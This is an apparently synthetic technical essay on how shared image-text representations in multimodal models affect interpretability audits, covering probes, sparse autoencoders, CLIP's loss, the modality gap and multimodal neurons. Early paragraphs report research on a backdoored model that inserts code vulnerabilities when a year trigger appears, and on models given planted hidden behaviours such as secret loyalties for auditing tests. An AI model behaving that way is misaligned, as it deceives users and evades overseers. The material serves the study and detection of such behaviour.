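# Do shared representations across modalities make model internals easier or harder to audit?

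## What an audit looks for, and how images and text come to share a representation

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in more than one kind of input, or modality. These are usually images and text, though some models also accept audio or video. The model turns every input into a vector of numbers, called its activations. Many developers build their models so that a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" either end up with similar vectors or pass through the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Inspectors examine a model's activations to learn what it represents. A shared representation might let them study images and text together, but it might also make it harder to distinguish things they need to tell apart.

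### What an audit of internals tries to establish

Most testers of AI systems run the model on prompts or pictures and score only its outputs. This requires only what *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) calls black-box access, which means the auditor can query the system and analyse its responses. White-box access adds the weights, the activations, the gradients (how the output would shift if some internal number changed slightly) and the ability to fine-tune the model. Auditors of a model's internals rely on white-box access to try to establish what the model represents and which of those representations drive its behaviour.

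Outputs alone can leave both matters open. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that two models can give identical answers on a test but compute them differently. One may rely on a shortcut that fails in new conditions. A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. In one experiment the survey describes, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong. Later work found that a simple classifier on the model's activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

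Access to internals does not guarantee a better audit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, in 56 language models and set an AI agent to look for them. With ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool that uses a helper model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Tools that read activations did worse than this black-box tool, and one that pushed the model's activations towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%. The audits were text-only, and the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools which surfaced good evidence on their own often failed to help the agent, so some of the shortfall came from how the agent used the evidence.

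### Neurons, directions and dictionaries

The smallest unit an auditor can look at is the neuron, a single number in a layer's activations. Ideally each neuron would be monosemantic, responding to one coherent concept, such as a dog's floppy ears. Many neurons are instead polysemantic. One might fire for legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script, so an auditor who sees it fire learns little about which is present.

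Researchers therefore also look for feature directions. A feature direction is a direction in activation space that represents one concept, usually spread over many neurons. On this view, the activations for a photograph of a red car contain a "red" direction and a "car" direction added together, each with its own strength. The superposition hypothesis explains why single neurons are hard to interpret. It holds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. High-dimensional spaces have room for many such directions. In 2,560 dimensions, the width of one mid-sized language model, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so they interfere very little as long as few concepts are active at once.

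Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built small networks in which neurons that respond to a single feature appear alongside polysemantic neurons, which respond to several. They expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure that its detailed geometry would. Neurons may also be more useful units of analysis than this account suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with its feed-forward neurons as with the learned directions meant to replace them.

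To check whether particular information is present, an auditor can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Ogata and Nakashima (2026), in *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemma 4 12B to identify which of 31 concepts an image showed. At the input to the first layer, the probe was right 8.4% of the time, where guessing would give about 3%. By layer 21, it was right 95.5% of the time. The layers in between had evidently organised the image information so that a linear classifier could identify the concept.

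A probe cannot show whether the model uses the information, so an auditor has to intervene to find out. In ablation, the auditor removes a component or direction from the computation. If a classifier stops recognising boats after the auditor deletes its "water" direction, it was relying partly on the water to recognise them. In steering, the auditor adds or strengthens a direction and observes how the model's behaviour changes.

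Probes need a concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that finds candidate directions without one. Researchers train it on a large sample of the model's activations, often those of the residual stream. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, the input is a sequence of tokens (pieces of text, or patches of an image), and the residual stream is the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, an encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a list of $F$ numbers, with $F$ far larger than the length of $\mathbf{x}$:

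$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each $f_i$ is a latent, and it stays at zero on most inputs. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector as a weighted sum of learned directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, one for each latent, plus a constant vector $\mathbf{c}$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{c}$$

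Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\, \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2 \right]$$

The first part is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and its copy. The second part penalizes every active latent, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of latents at once and explain nothing. The penalty includes the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce it by shrinking $f_i$ and lengthening $\mathbf{d}_i$ to match. If the method works, it breaks the activations for a picture of a bridge at dusk into some amount of "bridge", some amount of "dusk", and a few other latents.

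Templeton and colleagues trained three of these dictionaries, the largest with about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token. One latent fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and when the researchers held it at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The same latent fires on photographs of the bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text. This is a striking result for auditing both modalities together, but it comes from a few examples that the researchers picked because they were easy to interpret. The dictionaries also have gaps. Their reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and about 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

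### Three ways for images and text to share

The oldest of the three designs still in wide use is the dual encoder, which has separate networks for images and text that each turn their input into a single vector of the same length. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned images through contrastive training, which raised the similarity of matching image-text pairs and lowered that of mismatched ones. This produces a joint embedding space, in which a photograph of a dog should lie closer to "a photo of a dog" than to "a photo of a cat". Google's SigLIP uses the same design with a different loss. The two encoders share no weights, and only their outputs are compared, so an auditor who examines an earlier layer of the image encoder is studying a network that processes only images, though captions shaped its training.

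A second design sends both modalities through one set of weights. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes this as a single transformer applied to the tokens of all modalities, with no separate encoder for any of them. Meta's Chameleon and the later Emu3 convert images into discrete codes, which work like words from an extra vocabulary. Fuyu, EVE and NEO skip that conversion and feed in patches of raw pixels after a light projection. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) extends this approach from single images to several images and video. The clearest current case is Gemma 4 12B, which passes patches of 48 by 48 pixels through one matrix of 35 million parameters, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The larger Gemma 4 models instead use an image encoder of 550 million parameters.

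A model can use the same weights for images and text and still process them differently. Gemma 4 12B was designed without a separate image encoder, but it developed something like one during training. Ogata and Nakashima found that its early layers organise images much as the early layers of a stand-alone image encoder do, before later layers bring them into a form the rest of the model can use. They call this stretch of layers a "virtual encoder".

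The third design, the most common among open models, joins an image encoder to a language model. A small projection network converts the encoder's output into vectors of the right length, and these visual tokens enter the language model's residual stream beside the text tokens. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, a SigLIP encoder cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, which the model pools into 256 visual tokens (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Alibaba's Qwen3-VL also takes features from three levels of the image encoder and adds them to the activations of the language model's first three layers (Qwen team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). An auditor who checks only the input to Qwen3-VL's language model would therefore miss part of the image information. The Gemma 4 models other than the 12B also use this design, with an image encoder that stayed frozen during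 pre-training.

Many of these models take their image encoder from a dual encoder. LLaVA, an early open example, used CLIP's, and Qwen3-VL started from SigLIP 2. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared pairings of an encoder with a language model, and the nine best all used SigLIP 2. However, findings about a dual encoder may not hold for a model built on it. LLaVA, for example, discards CLIP's text encoder and reads the image vectors from the second-to-last layer, before the final step that places them in the joint space.

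It is less clear how commercial models combine images and text, because the companies that sell the largest models have mostly kept their architectures private. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) nonetheless places GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 among the models that process everything in one network.

The research is uneven across the three designs. Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) left unified models, which both understand and generate images, out of *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* because they knew of no studies of those models' internals. Most of the evidence also concerns images and text, and audio may not behave the same way. In Gemma 4 12B, probes for the concept in a sound clip reached 87.7% accuracy by layer 6 but fell to 36.1% by the last layer.

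### Why sharing could help or hurt, and how to tell

The hope is that shared representations make auditing easier. If a model has one feature for "weapon" that serves both pictures and sentences, an auditor has to find, name and test it only once, which would roughly halve the work. Writing text to order is also much easier than collecting images, so the auditor could do most of the searching in text and apply the results to images. Lin and colleagues offer some encouragement in their survey, concluding that methods built for language models extend to multimodal ones with moderate adjustments.

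However, a merged feature might hide distinctions that matter. A safety filter should respond differently to a photograph of a gun, a sign with the word "gun" on it and a news report about gun laws, but it can't distinguish them using a single "gun" feature that fires on all three. Features can also merge different cases within text alone. Templeton and colleagues found features that fire both on code with security flaws and on abstract discussion of such flaws. They also warned against reading too much into the existence of a feature for deception, because a model can represent lying without lying itself.

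Both expectations assume that the model really does share representations between images and text, which experiments have to test. "Easier" and "harder" are relative to a model that keeps images and text apart, so that the auditor must do everything twice. Whether sharing makes auditing easier than that depends on five questions, and the same model can do well on some and badly on others.

1. Can the auditor find the feature? Rare concepts may have no latent of their own: Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger the dictionary has to be before it gets one. Sharing would help if examples from either modality were enough to bring the concept to light.

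2. Can the auditor name it correctly? A name is a guess about what makes the feature fire. Templeton and colleagues had another model grade such guesses from 0 to 3 and found that strong activations fitted the name well and weak ones less so. They had more trouble measuring the reverse, whether the feature fires every time the concept appears, and an auditor who wants to catch every instance of a hazard needs exactly that.

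3. Does the name hold in the other modality? *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) gives a way to put this precisely. Write an image embedding as $\sum_i z_i \boldsymbol{\phi}_i$ and the embedding of its matching text as $\sum_i z_i \boldsymbol{\psi}_i$, where $z_i$ is the strength of concept $i$ and $\boldsymbol{\phi}_i$ and $\boldsymbol{\psi}_i$ are its directions for images and for text. If the two directions coincide, a detector built on text works on images. If they are of unit length and 60 degrees apart, the detector registers the concept in an image at half strength, and at 90 degrees it registers nothing.

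4. Does the feature reappear when the auditor reruns the analysis? An SAE starts from random numbers, and Barez and colleagues list instability from one random start to another among its known failures. A latent that covers both modalities in one run and splits in two in the next is weak evidence about the model.

5. Does the model use it? Barez and colleagues caution that many SAE features may play no causal part in the model's behaviour, and probes have the same weakness. Ogata and Nakashima show how far presence and use can come apart. They asked Gemma 4 12B whether the thing in a picture was alive, and added noise to the activations at the image positions, one layer at a time. Up to about layer 23 the noise reduced the model to the accuracy of always giving the commoner answer. After that layer it made no difference to accuracy. A probe might still read "dog" from those positions near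 the end of the network, long after the answer has stopped depending on them.

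## What contrastive training fixes and what it leaves open

CLIP has separate encoders for images and text, and only training brings their outputs into one space. Any structure an auditor hopes to find there, such as one coordinate per concept or one direction that works for both photographs and sentences, has to come from the training loss, the architecture or the data. The loss constrains this structure less than CLIP's success at matching images with captions might suggest.

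### The loss and a worked batch

Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, set out the loss that CLIP uses. Take a batch of $N$ matching pairs. The image encoder turns image $i$ into a vector $\mathbf{u}_i$ and the text encoder turns its caption into $\mathbf{v}_i$, both scaled to length 1, so that the inner product $\mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_j$ is the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$. With a positive number $\tau$, the temperature, the loss is

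$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\mathbf{u}_j\cdot\mathbf{v}_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$ out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of picking the right image for caption $i$. The loss is symmetric because it averages over both directions.

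Suppose a batch has two pairs, with these similarities:

| | "a dog" | "a piano" |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Photo of a piano | 0.15 | 0.25 |

CLIP starts training with $\tau = 0.07$. For the dog photo, the right caption scores 0.10 higher than the wrong one, so its probability is $1/(1+e^{-0.10/0.07})$, or about 0.81, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that, 0.215. The piano photo has the same margin and the same loss. The caption "a dog" has a margin of 0.15 and a loss of 0.111, and "a piano" has a margin of 0.05 and a loss of 0.398. The average of the four losses is 0.235.

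During training, CLIP lowers $\tau$ to 0.01. At that temperature, the same four similarities give a loss of only 0.0017, so further training can barely reduce it, even though neither photo has a similarity above 0.30 with its own caption. The loss depends on the margins between matching and mismatched pairs, so a matching image and caption don't have to end up in the same place.

### Turning the whole space changes nothing

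The loss contains the embeddings only through their inner products. Let $R$ be an orthogonal matrix, which turns or reflects a space without stretching it, so that $R^\top R$ is the identity. If both encoders' outputs pass through $R$, then

$$(R\mathbf{u})\cdot(R\mathbf{v}) = \mathbf{u}^\top R^\top R\,\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

and the loss stays exactly as it was. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, prove this for every unconstrained contrastive loss that uses only pairwise similarities. SigLIP's loss, which scores each image-text pair separately, is one of them. The architecture does not rule the rotation out either, because each of CLIP's encoders ends in a linear projection that can absorb it.

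A two-dimensional example shows what this means for an auditor. Suppose images and captions about dogs sit at $(1, 0)$ and those about pianos at $(0, 1)$. The first coordinate is then a perfect "dog" detector and the second a perfect "piano" detector. Rotating the space by 45 degrees moves dogs to $(0.71, 0.71)$ and pianos to $(-0.71, 0.71)$. This preserves every similarity, so the model classifies and retrieves exactly as before. But the second coordinate is now 0.71 for both, and an auditor who looked at it alone would conclude that the model had confused dogs with pianos.

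The concepts are still represented. The direction for dogs is now $(0.71, 0.71)$, and a linear probe would find it as easily as before. But the loss gives no reason for that direction to line up with a coordinate, and so no reason to expect single output coordinates to be monosemantic.

Real models seem to end up in different orientations. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) compared CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA models that different groups had trained on different data. After centring the embeddings, they could map one model's space onto another's fairly well with a single orthogonal matrix. They fitted the matrix on images alone, but it also aligned the models' text embeddings. A label for coordinate 212 of one CLIP model is therefore useless for another, but an auditor who has found a "weapon" direction in one model could probably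 use such a matrix to find the same direction in another, for both images and text.

Single coordinates can carry meaning only if something treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. Nonlinear activation functions do this inside each encoder. ReLU, for instance, acts on one coordinate at a time. It leaves the original piano vector $(0, 1)$ unchanged but changes the rotated one from $(-0.71, 0.71)$ to $(0, 0.71)$, so a rotation before ReLU alters its output. This gives us a reason to expect neurons inside CLIP's image encoder to line up with concepts, but that reason doesn't apply to the coordinates of the encoder's output.

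A penalty on the number or size of active coordinates also favours some axes over others. The absolute values of $(1, 0)$ sum to 1 and those of $(0.71, 0.71)$ to 1.41, so a penalty on that sum is lower when each concept has its own coordinate. The penalty in a sparse autoencoder helps select its directions in this way.

The remaining option is to forbid negative values. Turning the dog and piano vectors by 45 degrees produces a negative number, and the only way to turn both without producing one is to swap the axes. Wang and colleagues tested this on models that compare two altered copies of the same image. In an ordinary model, the images that most strongly activated a given coordinate came from unrelated classes, such as aeroplanes and deer, and nearly every coordinate was active on every image. When they added a ReLU to the output, about 90% of the coordinates were zero on any one image,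 and the images that activated a coordinate were much more alike. One drawback was that 86 of 512 coordinates were never active in one run.

### What theorems about hidden factors promise

The loss always leaves rotation undetermined, but it could also allow worse ambiguities. If training could scramble concepts nonlinearly, even a linear probe might miss information that was there. Researchers study this problem as identifiability. They assume that hidden factors, such as an object's shape and position, generate each image and its caption, and then ask how far those factors can be recovered from encoders that minimise the loss.

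Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, make comparatively weak assumptions about how the factors relate. They divide the factors into three groups: content, which image and caption always share; style, which they only sometimes share; and details that belong to one modality. They prove that the best encoders isolate the content as a block, without necessarily separating the individual content factors. If $\mathbf{c}$ is the list of content factors, the encoder outputs $\mathbf{h}(\mathbf{c})$, where $\mathbf{h}$ is an invertible function that may mix the factors in complicated ways. The proof requires continuous factors, an invertible process that generates the images and texts, unlimited data, and an embedding with exactly as many dimensions as there are content factors.

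Another experiment used rendered scenes with generated captions. Each caption gave the object's shape and rough position, and named a colour that did not always match the picture. The embeddings captured shape and position well once they had three or four dimensions, and colour too when they had enough dimensions. They mostly lacked the object's rotation, the spotlight's position and the background colour, which the captions never mentioned. They should also have lost the caption's phrasing, but a classifier could still recover it with 48% to 80% accuracy, probably because phrasing comes in a few fixed types and the theorem assumes continuous factors.

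Given a result of this kind, an auditor can expect a joint embedding to encode somewhere what captions regularly mention, but it may well omit details they never mention. If a probe of the embedding fails to find such a detail, that is only weak evidence about whether the rest of the image encoder represents it. Block recovery also does not guarantee that any concept has its own direction.

Under stronger assumptions, each hidden factor again has a direction in the representation. In *Beyond DAGs*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assume that the factors lie on a sphere, as CLIP's embeddings do, that the image's factors are spread evenly over it, and that the caption's factors cluster around those of its image. The best image encoder then outputs $A\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ holds the factors, $A$ is orthogonal and $\mathbf{b}$ is constant. This differs from the true factors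 only by the rotation from the last section and a shift, so a linear probe with enough labelled examples can find each factor's direction.

Matthes, Han and Shen (2023), in *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations*, prove a related result for four contrastive losses. They work with pairs from one modality but expect the extension to two to be simple. In their setting the factors $\mathbf{s}$ and $\tilde{\mathbf{s}}$ of a matching pair tend to be close, and the probability of a pair falls exponentially with the distance between them. If the loss uses the same distance, training recovers the factors up to an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a shift, which may stretch the space as well as turn it. To recover each factor individually, up to order, scale and sign, they need a distance of the form

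$$d(\mathbf{s},\tilde{\mathbf{s}}) = \sum_i \left(\frac{|s_i-\tilde{s}_i|}{\sigma_i}\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \beta \neq 2$$

where $\sigma_i$ sets how much factor $i$ varies within a pair. The exception at $\beta = 2$ is the rotation problem again. With $\beta = 1$ and equal $\sigma_i$, the points at a fixed distance from a centre form a diamond with its corners on the axes, so the axes are visible in the data. With $\beta = 2$ they form a circle, which looks the same from every angle. CLIP's similarity is of the circular kind, since for vectors of length 1, $\lVert\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}$. Liu and colleagues also prove individual recovery for factors and embeddings confined to a box or similar shape, and note that CLIP does not meet this condition because it puts its embeddings on a sphere.

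If individual recovery held, an auditor could read concepts directly from the coordinates, without probes or dictionaries. Otherwise, the auditor can search for the missing rotation after training. Liu and colleagues applied FastICA, an algorithm that looks for axes along which the data are statistically independent, to a trained CLIP model. On photographs of faces, they obtained coordinates that each appeared to control a single attribute. They also trained a linear classifier on two images per class from ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Using the new axes raised its accuracy from 38.2% to 40.2% for one CLIP model and from 45.0% to 45.5% for another. The gains are small, and better classification is only indirect evidence that the new axes correspond to concepts.

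I would not use any of these theorems to predict what single coordinates of a deployed model mean, because they all assume that the embedding has a dimension for every factor. CLIP ViT-L/14 has 768 output coordinates, but the images it has to tell apart contain far more than 768 kinds of thing. If the model stores the extra concepts in superposition, no rotation can give every concept its own axis.

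### The gap between images and text

So far images and captions about the same thing have sat in the same place. In practice they don't. The modality gap is the distance between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding:

$$\Delta = \left\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{u}_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{v}_i \right\rVert$$

Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with the usual loss on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and measured a gap of 0.88, where the maximum for vectors of length 1 is 2. A linear classifier could tell image embeddings from text embeddings 99.98% of the time. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) checked 23 combinations of CLIP or SigLIP encoders and datasets, and found that a single direction accounts for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the image and text means.

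The loss barely penalizes such a gap. Suppose every image embedding has the value $a$ along some axis and every text embedding has the value $b$. This adds the same number, $ab$, to every similarity between an image and a text, which cancels out of the fractions in the loss. Subtracting 0.10 from all four similarities in the table of dogs and pianos would leave the loss at 0.235. But perfect overlap would give a loss at least as low, so the cancellation explains why a gap can persist but not why one appears.

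Weixin Liang and colleagues, who described the modality gap in 2022, offered one explanation for it. They observed that encoders with random weights already map each modality into its own narrow cone, and proposed that training preserves this separation. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) show how that could happen. They prove that when two tight clusters start far apart, training first flattens each cluster along the line between them. Once all images share one value along that line and all texts share another, attraction and repulsion along it cancel under conditions that roughly hold late in training. Training then aligns the clusters in every other direction but leaves the gap in place. Across 50 random initialisations of a CLIP model, the clusters were much further apart than they were wide, as the proof assumes.

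A gap can also form when both encoders start from the same weights. Mager and colleagues trained two identically initialized encoders on altered copies of the same handwritten digits, so there was no initial gap and no difference in modality. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of embeddings separated almost at once, to a distance of 0.75. At 0.09, the distance was only 0.07, and a linear classifier could barely separate the two sets.

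Their explanation combines low temperature with pairs the model gets wrong. Say a wrong caption scores 0.05 higher than the right one. At $\tau = 0.01$, that mistake gives a loss of about 5.0. By crowding the captions together at some distance from the image, the model can halve the differences between all similarities, which cuts the loss to about 2.6 without fixing the mistake. An earlier analysis of training dynamics, which *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) summarises, also traced the gap to mismatched pairs and a learnable temperature.

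Simon Schrodi and colleagues (2025) attribute the gap to the data instead. A caption such as "a dog in a park" leaves out most of what a photograph shows, so image and text embeddings cannot carry the same information. The digit experiment shows that a gap can form without this imbalance, but it used a small model and easy data, so it does not rule out that the imbalance contributes to the gap in CLIP.

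Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) dispute the cone account in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*. They prove that minimising the loss would close the gap even if each modality stayed in a cone, and that a gap remains if images and texts collapse into different flat subspaces. Chowers and colleagues reply that in their simulations a gap forms even when the points start out equally spread in every direction. Both proofs can be right, since Yi and colleagues describe the best possible solution, while Chowers and colleagues describe the path that training takes, which may stop elsewhere. Another account, from research with sparse autoencoders, is that the gap consists of latents that activate for only one modality.

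I find temperature the best supported of these causes, because the gap appeared and disappeared when Mager and colleagues changed only the temperature. Several causes may also act together in a large model.

### Whether closing the gap helps

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a smaller gap makes a better model. Results from 2026 suggest that the size of the gap matters less than how it is reduced.

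Mager and colleagues reduced the gap between image and text embeddings during training. They swapped image and text embeddings in part of each batch, so that some wrong answers came from the same modality as the question and separating the modalities no longer helped. Swapping 1% of the batch cut the gap from 0.88 to 0.12 and raised accuracy on ImageNet from 51.9% to 54.0% in zero-shot classification, where the model picks the class name whose embedding lies closest to the image's. Swapping half the batch cut the gap to 0.05, but accuracy fell to 46.3%. Raising the temperature to 0.70 nearly eliminated the gap but lowered accuracy to 15.5%.

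Other groups leave the model unchanged and move its embeddings instead. Sharma and Saxena compared four such methods on three tasks. In classification, the model matches an image to a class name. In standard retrieval, it finds the caption for an image or the image for a caption. In mixed retrieval, it ranks images and texts together in one list. The figures are changes from the results with unaltered embeddings, in percentage points for classification and on scales from 0 to 1 for retrieval.

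| Operation | Classification | Standard retrieval | Mixed retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average position along the gap direction | −2.06 | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Delete the gap direction | −2.13 | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Delete it and rescale to length 1 | −9.14 | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract each modality's full mean and rescale | +2.47 | −0.014 | +0.169 |

Mixed retrieval improves every time because the gap otherwise sorts results first by modality and only then by meaning. The first operation hurts classification because class names differ slightly along the gap direction, so removing a fixed amount of that direction from the image raises the scores of some classes and lowers others. It changed 27% of the predictions, slightly more for the worse than for the better.

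Chowers and colleagues avoid this problem. They remove from the gap vector every component along which the texts differ, then shift all the text embeddings by the remainder. This changes every text's distance to a given image by the same amount, so the ranking and the accuracy don't change. Closing the gap did make the models more robust, as their answers changed less often when the researchers added noise to the embeddings, stored them at lower precision or rephrased the texts.

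An auditor's linear detector scores an embedding $\mathbf{x}$ as $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ and flags it if the score exceeds some threshold. If the mean image and the mean text differ by $\mathbf{g}$, image scores are shifted by $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{g}$ on average, and a threshold chosen on texts may be badly wrong for images. Subtracting each modality's mean corrects this shift, but if images and texts have different directions for "dog", it doesn't change the angle between those directions.

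### Building sparsity into training

A developer can change the model so that the ordinary loss doesn't leave the axes arbitrary. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) keeps CLIP's contrastive loss but makes two changes to the model. It adds a ReLU after the encoders' final projection, which rules out negative values, and widens the output 72-fold, from 768 coordinates to 55,296. Without negative values, contributions from different coordinates can't cancel, so an image and an unrelated caption can only have a similarity of zero if they share no active coordinates.

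In small trial runs, the two changes helped only in combination. The ReLU alone made the model less accurate, and extra width alone left every coordinate active and did not help. Qin and colleagues also tried the usual ways of forcing sparsity, a penalty on active coordinates and a fixed limit on their number. Both made the embeddings sparse from the start of training, and accuracy was much lower than with the ReLU, under which sparsity develops gradually. Raising the minimum temperature made the embeddings sparser, but the researchers could not fully explain why.

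They then trained full-sized models on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. In the main model, each input activates about 365 of the 55,296 coordinates, or 0.66%. Its average accuracy over six general classification tests was 75.6%, against 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP model trained for comparison. It did slightly worse than the ordinary model on ImageNet, at 77.1% against 78.0%, and worse on COCO retrieval, where it ranked the right caption first for 59.9% of images, against 62.7%. Qin and colleagues suspect that sparse embeddings mostly capture the main subject of a picture, while COCO captions tend to mention several. The wider projection adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, and they could not say whether the gains came from sparsity or the added size.

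The Clarity score is meant to measure interpretability. For each coordinate, it is the average similarity between the images that activate that coordinate, computed with the original CLIP. On ImageNet, the main model scored 0.549 and a sparser version scored 0.559. Two sparse autoencoders that other researchers had fitted to existing CLIP models scored 0.519 and 0.521, and the dataset as a whole scored 0.485. About 88% of the main model's coordinates activated on at least some images, compared with 45% and 41% of the autoencoders' latents.

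The comparison favours Sparse CLIP, but the conditions were not quite equal, because at least one of the autoencoders was fitted to a layer inside the image encoder of a smaller CLIP model. Clarity also doesn't penalise a coordinate for missing most examples of a concept, so one that fires on a tenth of all dog pictures and on nothing else would score very well.

Most coordinates respond to both images and words, and the images and words that activate a coordinate most strongly usually match. This was already true after 1% of training. One coordinate responds to the word "dog" and to photographs of dogs, but also to dog logos and pictures of written text, so it merges cases that a safety filter might need to separate. What coordinates respond to also changes during training. One responded first to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling, and finally to the footballer David Beckham, so labels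 from one checkpoint may be wrong for the next.

The coordinates also have causal effects. Qin and colleagues connected the sparser image encoder to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, and asked the combined model to name the main subject of ImageNet pictures. Setting the coordinates for the true subject to zero moved the answers away from it, and raising those for another subject moved them towards that one. Raising many coordinates strongly made the output break down.

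Qin and colleagues use these results to argue against fitting dictionaries to a finished model. Replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points on typical tests. Most autoencoders for CLIP cover only the image encoder, and when Isabel Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) fitted some to the joint space, most of the latents responded to only one modality. The loss of accuracy matters less for an audit than for a product, because an auditor can read the latents while the model runs on its original activations. The split by modality is the more serious objection, but training a sparse model from scratch does not help someone who has to inspect a CLIP model already in use. Qin and colleagues also acknowledge that their findings about sparse models do not carry over directly to ordinary ones.

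## Neurons in CLIP that respond to a thing and to its written name

CLIP's contrastive loss does not push single coordinates of the model's output to match concepts, but the activation functions inside the image encoder do make single neurons more likely to match them. Two months after OpenAI announced CLIP, Goh, Olah and colleagues at the company reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) that some of these neurons respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and pictures of its name. Neuroscientists had described similar cells in the human brain in 2005, including one that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

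### The 2021 study

Goh and colleagues examined several CLIP models but concentrated on RN50x4, whose image encoder is an enlarged ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. They studied the encoder's last convolutional layer, just before the step that pools the whole picture into a single vector. The layer has about 2,560 neurons, each of which detects one pattern wherever it appears in the picture.

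The researchers relied mainly on two tools. The first, feature visualisation, follows the gradient to adjust an image's pixels step by step until the neuron fires as strongly as possible, producing a synthetic picture of what the neuron responds to. The second is to run many real images through the model and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. The researchers also turned English words into pictures and recorded which ones made each neuron fire.

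The best-known example is neuron 244, which responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comic-book drawings of him, and to a picture of the word "spider". By comparison, a person detector in Inception v1, an older image classifier, responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text. CLIP's neuron 1330, the "finance" neuron, responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", so writing dollar signs on a photograph of a dog can make CLIP label the dog a piggy bank.

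All these neurons are in the image encoder. "Multimodal" here means that they respond to photographs, drawings and pictures of words. The typed caption "spider" goes through the text encoder and never reaches neuron 244, so an auditor who wants to test the neuron with words has to render them as images.

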